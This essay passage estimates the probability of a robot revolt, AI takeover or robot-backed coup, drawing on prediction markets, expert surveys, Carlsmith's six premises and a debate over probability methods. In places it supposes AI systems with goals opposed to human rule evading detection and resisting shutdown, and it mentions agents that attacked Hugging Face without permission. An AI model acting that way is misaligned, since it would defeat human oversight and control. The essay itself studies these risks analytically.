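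Kulveit and colleagues think a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it became a threat. That would require surveillance and policing far better than any government has shown, in place before the unrest began. If people lost their jobs before the state had automated its police, rioters would still face human officers, some of whom might sympathise with them.

The form of the protest matters as well as its timing. In Chenoweth's data, nonviolent campaigns have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. A campaign for shorter hours and a share of the profits could win over people on the government's side, and would probably win over more people than burning delivery robots. Marciniak (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that collective bargaining, taxes and competition policy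 will help determine who gains from AI.

Resistance is also likely to succeed in some countries and fail in others. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger tradition of protecting workers, to absorb job losses better than the United States, so he doubts that displacement would be global. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that do not, and then feel pressure to follow. A country could therefore limit AI and still face richer and better-armed neighbours that had not.

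Early, organised unrest probably makes gradual displacement less likely, because governments still need the protesters. Violent unrest could make a robot-backed coup more likely. A frightened government might arm robots against the rioters, as people do in *R.U.R.*, and whoever controlled those robots could later use them to stay in power.

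## What experts, forecasters and markets expect

No published forecast appears to give the chance that humans will lose control of a state because of humanoid robots. Traders on the prediction website Manifold have given a "robot uprising" by 2035 a 10 per cent chance, but under the market's rules a hacker sending a city's cars out of town for a day would count as one. Most other figures concern AI in general. Many measure deaths, though a coup or a gradual loss of power might cause very few.

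The prediction market is Manifold's *Will there be a robot uprising by 2035?* The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which questioned 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, which it summarised in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and now questions a standing panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* gives the panel's overall forecasts.

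Several other figures come from news reports and blogs. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports one safety researcher's estimate, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a public poll. Nautilus reported a vote among roboticists. Percentages in the table are medians (the middle answer) unless otherwise noted.

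| Who answered | When | Event | By when | Figure | Robots mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold traders | March 2026 | Machines deliberately disrupt a major city for 24 hours | End of 2035 | 10% (price) | Yes, and cars count |
| Roboticists, in Nautilus | 2026 | Humanoids replace most human workers | 2050 | 80% voted no before a debate, 90% after | Yes |
| AI researchers, for AI Impacts | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% | No |
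| Tournament participants | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% | No |
| Standing panel, in Insider.gr | May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 2.4% | No |
| Panel experts, for the Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Two of eight large democracies turn authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | 2040 | About 25% | No |
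| Panel, for the Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | No |
| Over 270 AI experts, in NDTV | 2026 | AI kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion, without more safeguards | Five years | 10% | No |
| Evan Hubinger, in the Los Angeles Times | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% | No |
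| American adults, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | No date | 53% called it somewhat or very likely | No |

### The robot uprising market

The market's creator took the idea from *I, Robot*, a 2004 film in which robots turn on people, and deliberately loosened the conditions. The market resolves as "yes" only if all of these happen by the end of 2035:

- automata cause widespread disruption by failing to do their normal tasks;
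- the disruption covers at least one major metropolitan area;
- an AGI or a malicious human intends it;
- it lasts at least 24 hours;
- people do not see the machines' actions as directly benefiting both their owners and society.

The creator's example of a "yes" is a hacker who takes over every Tesla in a city and has the cars drive beyond the city limits for a full day. This would be an act of sabotage rather than revolution that would involve no humanoids and would not have to kill anyone.

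The rules would also miss gradual displacement and any coup that caused no disruption. The film's plot might not qualify either. One trader pointed out that its robots act for the good of humanity as a whole, and the market's creator agreed that this was debatable.

The market price therefore doesn't measure the chance of a revolt. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in fifty of the events that met the market's rules also made a government lose control of its state. A 10 per cent chance of a "yes" would then imply a 0.2 per cent chance of such a revolution by 2035. Coups and displacement that the rules exclude would add to that chance.

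Ten per cent may also be too high for the event that the rules describe. On Manifold, which uses play money, a trader who buys "no" at 90 receives 100 if the event has not happened by the end of 2035. That is a gain of 11 per cent in nearly ten years, or about 1 per cent a year. Someone who thought the true chance was 3 per cent would have little reason to tie up play money for that long to correct the price.

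Prices on such markets can also depend on very few traders. Manifold's *Will 100 million humanoid robots have been produced by 2035?* stood at 33 per cent in December 2025 with 59 traders, one of whom expected only about 10 million robots. Another Manifold market, *Will we have near-complete automation of the world economy before 2035?*, stood at 21 per cent in May 2026 with 85 traders. It resolves as "yes" if machines or their owners account for 90 per cent of world output, which could happen while human owners and voters kept all their political power.

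Another problem with markets on human extinction is that nobody could collect on a correct bet that it will happen. *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets, includes one on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly. The list also warns that many of the markets attract little trading.

### The roboticists' vote

At a robotics conference in China in 2026, about 3,000 people attended a staged debate on whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80 per cent voted no before the debate and 90 per cent after it, so roughly half of the minority changed sides.

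If everyone in the hall had thought the event 40 per cent likely, they would all have voted no, so the result does not mean that roboticists put the chance at 10 or 20 per cent.

Ken Goldberg, who voted no, credited the shift to an argument by Andra Keay, one of the speakers. She pointed out that American unemployment had stayed roughly constant through the arrival of the car, the computer and the mobile phone. Her argument concerns whether new jobs appear when old ones go, and roboticists, whose expertise is in what the machines can do, know no more about that than other people do.

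The interviewer from Nautilus suggested that the audience might share a blind spot, since their careers depend on the field being taken seriously but not overhyped. Goldberg replied that the audience members work with robots and know their limits. That is a good answer about robots in 2026 but a weaker one about robots in 2050. The vote is also relevant only to gradual displacement, since a coup would not require robots to replace most workers.

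### AI researchers and the wording of questions

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked four questions about something like human extinction. Every respondent estimated the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, and answered one of three more direct questions. The median answer was 5 per cent on three of the four questions and 10 per cent on the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

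The 10 per cent figure came from a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by *human inability to control* advanced AI. A more general question, about the same outcome caused by AI advances of any kind, produced 5 per cent. The general event includes the specific one, so its figure should have been at least as high. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

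Opinions differed less than the medians did. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, depending on the question. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once slightly more than half of them say 10 or above.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports a 50 per cent chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047. It puts the 50 per cent date for the full automation of every occupation at 2116, 69 years later, although the two events sound nearly the same. Any date for gradual displacement drawn from such a survey therefore depends heavily on which question is used.

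Newspapers also narrowed the event being forecast. Headlines in January 2024 said researchers saw a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's direct questions also covered disempowerment, which is more relevant to the odds of a revolution because people can lose control of their governments and survive.

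The 5 per cent median has hardly changed. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports the same median for an "extremely bad" outcome in 2016 and 2022, and notes that other researchers got 2 per cent from a similar question. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines that outperform people at everything moved 13 years earlier, but the estimated risk did not change. Many respondents may be using 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

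The outcomes in older surveys were vaguer. In 2012 and 2013, four groups of experts surveyed for Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces a newer edition of AI Impacts' survey, carried out in 2024, but gives no median for extinction.

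Who is surveyed can change the answer more than how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the figure from AI researchers in general. People who think a risk is large are more likely to study it for a living, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias, and Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The check could not rule out that worried researchers within each group were more willing to answer.

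### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other dangers with *superforecasters*, people with a track record of unusually accurate forecasts. Participants formed teams, exchanged arguments and competed for cash prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two main events they considered were "catastrophe", meaning the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction", meaning a fall in the population to below 5,000.

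The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about almost everything. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6 per cent, against the superforecasters' 1 per cent. The gap was wider on AI than on most other dangers. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure.

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap, perhaps partly because participants argued less than the design intended. That explanation rests on one participant's memory of one team, shared in a comment on Astral Codex Ten. The participant recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and that one member thought humanity could not end unless God decided it should.

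The Forecasting Research Institute's later paper, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, reports on 22 people who disagreed about AI and worked together to find out why. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12 per cent. Neither group changed its estimate much. They then looked for events in the next few years that would change their minds, and expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

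The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. This event was broader, since it included major falls in population and very low well-being. Still, the groups seem to disagree largely about how soon AI could do such harm, and arguments about whether machines might turn on people would not settle that.

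The outcomes of some of the tournament's short-range questions are now known. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the AI advances that later happened an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and specialists had given them 24.6 per cent. "They were all wrong", according to the headline of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025). The specialists' forecasts were closer, which is a reason to trust them more about what AI will be able to do. This is a weaker reason to trust them about mass death or lost elections, because no forecaster has a scored record on machines taking political power.

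### The 2026 panel

The institute put the same definition of an AI catastrophe to its standing panel between May and June 2026.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

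The gap for 2100 has shrunk from nearly sixfold to about twofold, but this does not show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups of experts differ. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry and policy researchers, while the tournament attracted specialists willing to spend months on questions about human extinction.

Superforecasters used to expect slower AI progress than experts did, but on at least one measure they now expect faster progress, while still seeing less danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public for AI that succeeds at 80 per cent of eight-hour software tasks.

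The panel's forecasts for different speeds of AI progress are the most useful for assessing the risk from robots. The Forecasting Research Institute described a slow world, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at physical as well as mental tasks. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2 per cent in the slow world and 10 per cent in the rapid one. Only the rapid world would have robots good enough to replace soldiers, miners and electricians in the next few years.

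Experts may be underestimating the likelihood of that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If so, the experts' overall estimate of 5 per cent should probably be closer to 10. However, the tests measured software, and robots' hands have improved more slowly.

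The panel's forecast of authoritarian rule is more relevant to a robot-backed coup or gradual displacement than any forecast of deaths. On the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which the forecast uses, China and Russia are the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. If AI progress is rapid, experts see about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Those who expected more authoritarian states cited surveillance, censorship and repression, none of which requires robots. An elected leader can also dismantle a democracy without a coup. The estimate therefore covers far more than robots keeping a ruler in power.

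Panellists hardly mentioned humanoids in their written reasons for their other forecasts. As possible causes of mass deaths, they listed engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and an AI that turned on humanity, according to Insider.gr. For a smaller event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, they most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. The panel has also been asked a round of questions on robotics, but its forecasts of catastrophe do not separate robots from other AI.

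Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel are easy to misquote. The institute asked panellists what share of their colleagues would later say that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute's report at first presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that 23 per cent of colleagues would say "rapid" would also answer 23 per cent, while thinking there was no chance that a majority would say so.

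### The public

YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles reports that 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it would probably become too advanced for humans to control. There does not appear to be a sound poll on whether robots will rebel.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where the median member of the public gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Destroying humanity would far exceed either threshold. The samples differ, and the poll set no date, so some respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. More probably, respondents who chose "somewhat likely" were expressing worry rather than estimating a probability above one half. The poll is good evidence that many voters would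 listen to a politician who wanted to restrict AI, but it is a poor guide to what AI will do.

### Individual estimates

Hubinger's figure drew wide attention in September 2026 because he works on AI safety at Anthropic and his colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned in protest at the risks. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the subject, do not offer a percentage but argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

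People inside AI companies see systems that outsiders do not, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously. But they tend to work with people who share their assumptions, so ten estimates of 10 per cent may be little more evidence than one. It is also hard to tell whether their incentives favour high or low estimates, because a high estimate makes their employer's product sound powerful but can also bring regulation and end a career.

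In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that such claims cannot be proved or disproved. A simple calculation supports her. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and an observer finds them equally credible. Extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts, and if humanity survives, the observer should favour the lower one by only 0.999 to 0.9, or 53 per cent to 47.

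Forecasts of smaller events on the way to a robot revolution, such as a hijacked fleet of robots or a machine that resists shutdown outside a laboratory, would be easier to check. Making them requires forecasters to list the steps that lead to their final number, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI. Most individuals who offer a percentage have not published such a list.

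## Calculating a probability, and why the results differ so widely

A forecaster can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by listing the steps that lead to it, giving each a probability and multiplying them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for AI takeover and got about 5 per cent. Superforecasters' probabilities for the same steps multiply to about 0.2 per cent. The method shows where people disagree, but multiplying turns modest disagreements about the steps into a very large one about the result.

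### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

| By 2070 | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
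|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
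| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40 per cent for the fifth premise, for example, is Carlsmith's estimate for a world in which AI systems have already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas. He thought the situation would look dire by then, but people might still regain control.

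Carlsmith warned readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. An increase of that size requires only modest changes to the premises, since raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent would double the original figure.

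Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* also gives a figure above 10 per cent for the chance that he will live to see humans permanently lose power to AI. When he moved to Anthropic in 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He gave no deadline for this, so his estimate may not have risen further.

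### Where the forecasters disagree

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to assess the premises, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their final median estimates from May 2023. Other reviewers answered the same questions, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and David Thorstad, the critic of power-seeking theorems.

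| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Humans lose power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
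| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree about when the technology will arrive, but their overall probabilities differ by a factor of about two million. Their answers to the third and fifth premises account for a factor of more than 140,000. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore do little to narrow the gap. To narrow it, they would have to agree on whether developers can make AI safe and whether people could contain it if developers failed.

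The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but they gave a lower overall figure because they had much more confidence in people's ability to limit the damage. They also doubted that humans losing power would be a catastrophe, a question Carlsmith regards as largely philosophical. A forecast of a robot revolution can leave that question out, because humans would have lost control of a state whether or not the machines governed well.

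The superforecasters' 1 per cent is five times the product of their medians. This need not be a mistake, since the median forecaster may be a different person on each premise. Over a longer period, to 2200, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 6 per cent if AGI arrives by 2070.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. People also tend to disagree about several premises at once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites research that divides AI experts into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone in the first camp will probably assign low probabilities to most of the later premises.

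### An illustrative estimate for a robot revolt

The same method can give a probability that a robot revolt succeeds by 2050. The inputs below are invented to show how the calculation works, so the result is not a forecast. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Central case | Every input 1.5 times higher | Every input 1.5 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable fleets of humanoids exist | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
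| The systems that control them have goals opposed to human rule | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Nobody detects this in time | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| They attempt a revolt with robots as their force | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| The revolt succeeds | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| **All five** | **0.3%** | **2.5%** | **0.04%** |

The central case is

0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00324

or about 0.3 per cent. The high and low results differ by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or nearly sixty. Yet the disagreement behind any single row is ordinary. One person might give a revolt a 20 per cent chance of success and another 45 per cent, and both could defend their answers by pointing to the 26 per cent success rate of violent campaigns.

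A forecaster reaches either extreme only by being wrong in the same direction on all five inputs. If each input were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors were independent, this would happen only one time in sixteen. But a person who distrusts AI developers may give high probabilities for the second, third and fourth steps for the same reason. Carlsmith found that drawing his inputs at random narrowed his range somewhat, but said that this missed some of the correlations between the inputs.

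Halving any input halves the result, so research is most useful on the step people are least certain about. History gives some guidance on whether revolts succeed, and manufacturers' sales will show whether fleets are growing. There is no comparable record for the second step, which concerns the machines' goals. Changing that input alone from 0.2 to 0.001 would reduce the estimate to about 0.0016 per cent, while changing it to 0.75 would raise it to about 1.2 per cent.

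### How long chains push estimates down

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published an article listing six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2 per cent chance. If the chance of surviving each stage were 50 per cent, the chance of surviving all six would be about 1.6 per cent. Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses the article to illustrate the error of listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a very small one.

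One cause is a reluctance to give high probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80 per cent for any stage will give at most 11 per cent to an event that requires ten stages, and about 1 per cent to one that requires twenty. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied about an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 per cent chance of then getting through the convention. Either number might have sounded overconfident by itself. The article also warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

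Another cause is treating steps as independent when they are not. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about robots. In a careless world, each of the last three steps in the robot estimate has a 55 per cent chance, and in a careful world each has a 5 per cent chance. The average for each step is 30 per cent, as in the table, and multiplying the three averages gives 2.7 per cent. But the true chance of all three is

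0.5 × 0.55³ + 0.5 × 0.05³ = 0.083

or 8.3 per cent, three times as high. If nobody has detected the machines' goals, the world is probably a careless one, so the later steps become more likely too. With this correction, the estimate for a successful revolt rises from 0.3 to 1 per cent.

One step can also make later steps less likely. Carlsmith expected serious but limited failures to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. If a failed robot revolt in one country made every other government inspect its robots, the next attempt would be less likely to succeed. A forecaster who ignored this would overestimate the risk.

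Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps, and Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't show otherwise. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics Yudkowsky had criticised, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* He pointed out that people often use it to predict how many will complete each stage of a process, and that these predictions do pretty well. But businesses can check such predictions against thousands of customers, and no similar check is possible for a robot revolt.

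People who judge a chain of events by intuition tend to make the opposite error. Farnam Street quotes a 1974 finding by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. They start from the probability of one event and do not lower it enough.

Carlsmith tried to check for these errors by reducing his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also multiply to about 5 per cent. The check is weak, as he acknowledged, because he already knew the first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

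### Counting other pathways without counting them twice

A chain of premises gives the probability of only one route to an outcome. Carlsmith describes his 5 per cent as a lower bound even for takeovers by power-seeking AI, since some might happen without all six premises being true. For example, people without strong incentives to build dangerous systems might still do so out of scientific curiosity. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong humans too much power, which would include most robot-backed coups.

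The robot estimate has the same limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances by 2050 are 0.3 per cent for a successful revolt, 0.2 per cent for a hijacking that brings down a government and 1 per cent for a successful robot-backed coup. Counting only the revolt would leave out most of the total probability.

Simply adding the three figures gives 1.5 per cent, but a hijacking by an AI acting without human orders is also a revolt. If such cases have a probability of 0.1 per cent, the sum counts them twice, and the correct total is 1.4 per cent. For two pathways the rule is

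P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Double counting matters more when the probabilities are large. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding alternatives can inflate an estimate, just as adding stages can shrink one. If four pathways each had a 30 per cent chance, adding those chances would give an impossible 120 per cent. The chance of at least one occurring would be 76 per cent if the pathways were independent, but could be as low as 30 per cent if all four depended on the same software flaw.

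### How evidence should change an estimate

A forecaster who starts with a probability of 1 per cent still has to decide what to do when something happens. Suppose that a fleet of robots resists being switched off, and that such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for a robot revolution as in one that is not. The forecaster can update in three steps:

1. Turn the 1 per cent into odds of 1 to 99.
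2. Multiply the first number by 3, which gives odds of 3 to 99.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 3/(3 + 99), or about 2.9 per cent.

The risk has roughly tripled, but a revolution is still unlikely. This calculation uses Bayes' rule with a *likelihood ratio* of 3. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and the video from the Saratov electronics shop should be given a ratio close to 1.

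The absence of an incident is also evidence. Suppose the fleet had a 60 per cent chance of resisting by 2035 if a revolution was coming and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. If 2035 passes without resistance, the likelihood ratio is 40/80, or one half, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent. It is a mistake to raise the estimate after every alarming incident but never lower it in quiet years.

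Two incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the estimate from 1 to about 8 per cent if they were independent, and by less if they had the same cause. Nearly all of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, so they count as far fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence. The attack is also much better evidence that machines can cooperate without permission than that they want to rule, so it should affect some steps of an estimate more than others.

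Carlsmith's reaction to the superforecasters shows how expectations matter. He reasoned that higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, so their lower numbers ought to make him somewhat less worried. But he had mostly expected them to disagree with him, and their written arguments did not persuade him, so he changed his estimate only a little. This is reasonable, although someone who did not want to change their mind could use the same reasoning as an excuse.

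### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They discuss human extinction caused by AI, but much of their argument applies to a robot revolution.

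Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. The second is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids, for example, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, it is the only one available for extinction by AI, which has neither a close precedent nor a reliable theory.

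Narayanan and Kapoor think the basis for a probability estimate matters because governments have to justify limits on people's freedom. If a government bans the release of certain AI models because of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the companies that lose money can fairly ask where the 10 per cent came from. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because worried people are more likely to make them. Officials may not understand the numbers they receive. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent.

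The numbers can also mislead when officials combine them with a cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the standard formula, in which *E* is the event and *L* is the loss, counted as zero if *E* does not happen:

expected loss = P(*E*) × average loss if *E* happens

If a successful robot revolt would kill 10 million people, the illustrative estimates of 0.04, 0.3 and 2.5 per cent give expected losses of roughly 4,000, 30,000 and 250,000 lives. These expected losses are therefore as uncertain as the probabilities, which differ about sixtyfold. If someone treats the loss of all future generations as nearly infinite, even a tiny probability will outweigh every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

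In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy. Two of her reasons, according to a summary posted below the piece, are that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement scenario planning. Tracking accuracy works for AI progress, where forecasters get results every few months, but it helps much less with a robot revolution, which may never produce a result.

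Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A reader of their essay asked how they can know this if nobody can estimate the danger. They also recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader thought governments should check that these policies would be adequate if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, and it does not show that the risk is low.

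The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has published the pair's later work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they again gave no probabilities but tried to make testable predictions. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that precaution is sometimes justified but demands better reasons for it when less restrictive measures are available. The pair prefer to improve resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects to labelling some dangers "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

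Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 5 per cent or 0.3 per cent as a measurement. Their objection about precedents is weaker against forecasts of a robot-backed coup, which can start from the record of past coups. And some decisions do not need a precise number. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a probability of doom society should accept in return for faster economic growth, rather than estimating the true probability.

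The same approach works for safeguards. Suppose a remote shutdown system costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a successful revolt, which would cost $1 trillion. The system is worth buying if it lowers the probability of such a revolt by more than 0.1 percentage points, so people who disagree about the risk need to settle only whether it is above 0.2 per cent. Someone who estimates 2.5 per cent and someone who estimates 0.3 per cent should both buy the system, even though one estimate is about eight times the other, but someone who estimates 0.04 per cent should not.

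### What one outcome can prove

As with forecasts of extinction, the absence of a robot revolution would be only weak evidence for a low estimate over a high one. Suppose two equally credible forecasters put the chance of a revolution by 2050 at 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. If none happens by then, an observer should favour the second forecaster by only 50.2 per cent to 49.8. If one does happen, the observer should favour the first by ten to one, although both considered it very unlikely.

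The evidence would favour the more confident forecaster by 20 to 1 only after about 330 independent questions of this kind had all been answered "no". Similarly, Trump's victory alone does not show that Silver's 2 per cent estimate was unreasonable, because events with a 2 per cent chance happen one time in fifty.

A good record on other questions is limited evidence that a forecaster can judge the probability of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, the better forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher. Under another rule, it would take about a trillion.

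Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. If all the questions were about events with a true chance below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such overestimates impossible to detect. Their conclusion still holds in practice, because no forecaster has a record of 1,000 resolved questions about very unlikely political disasters.

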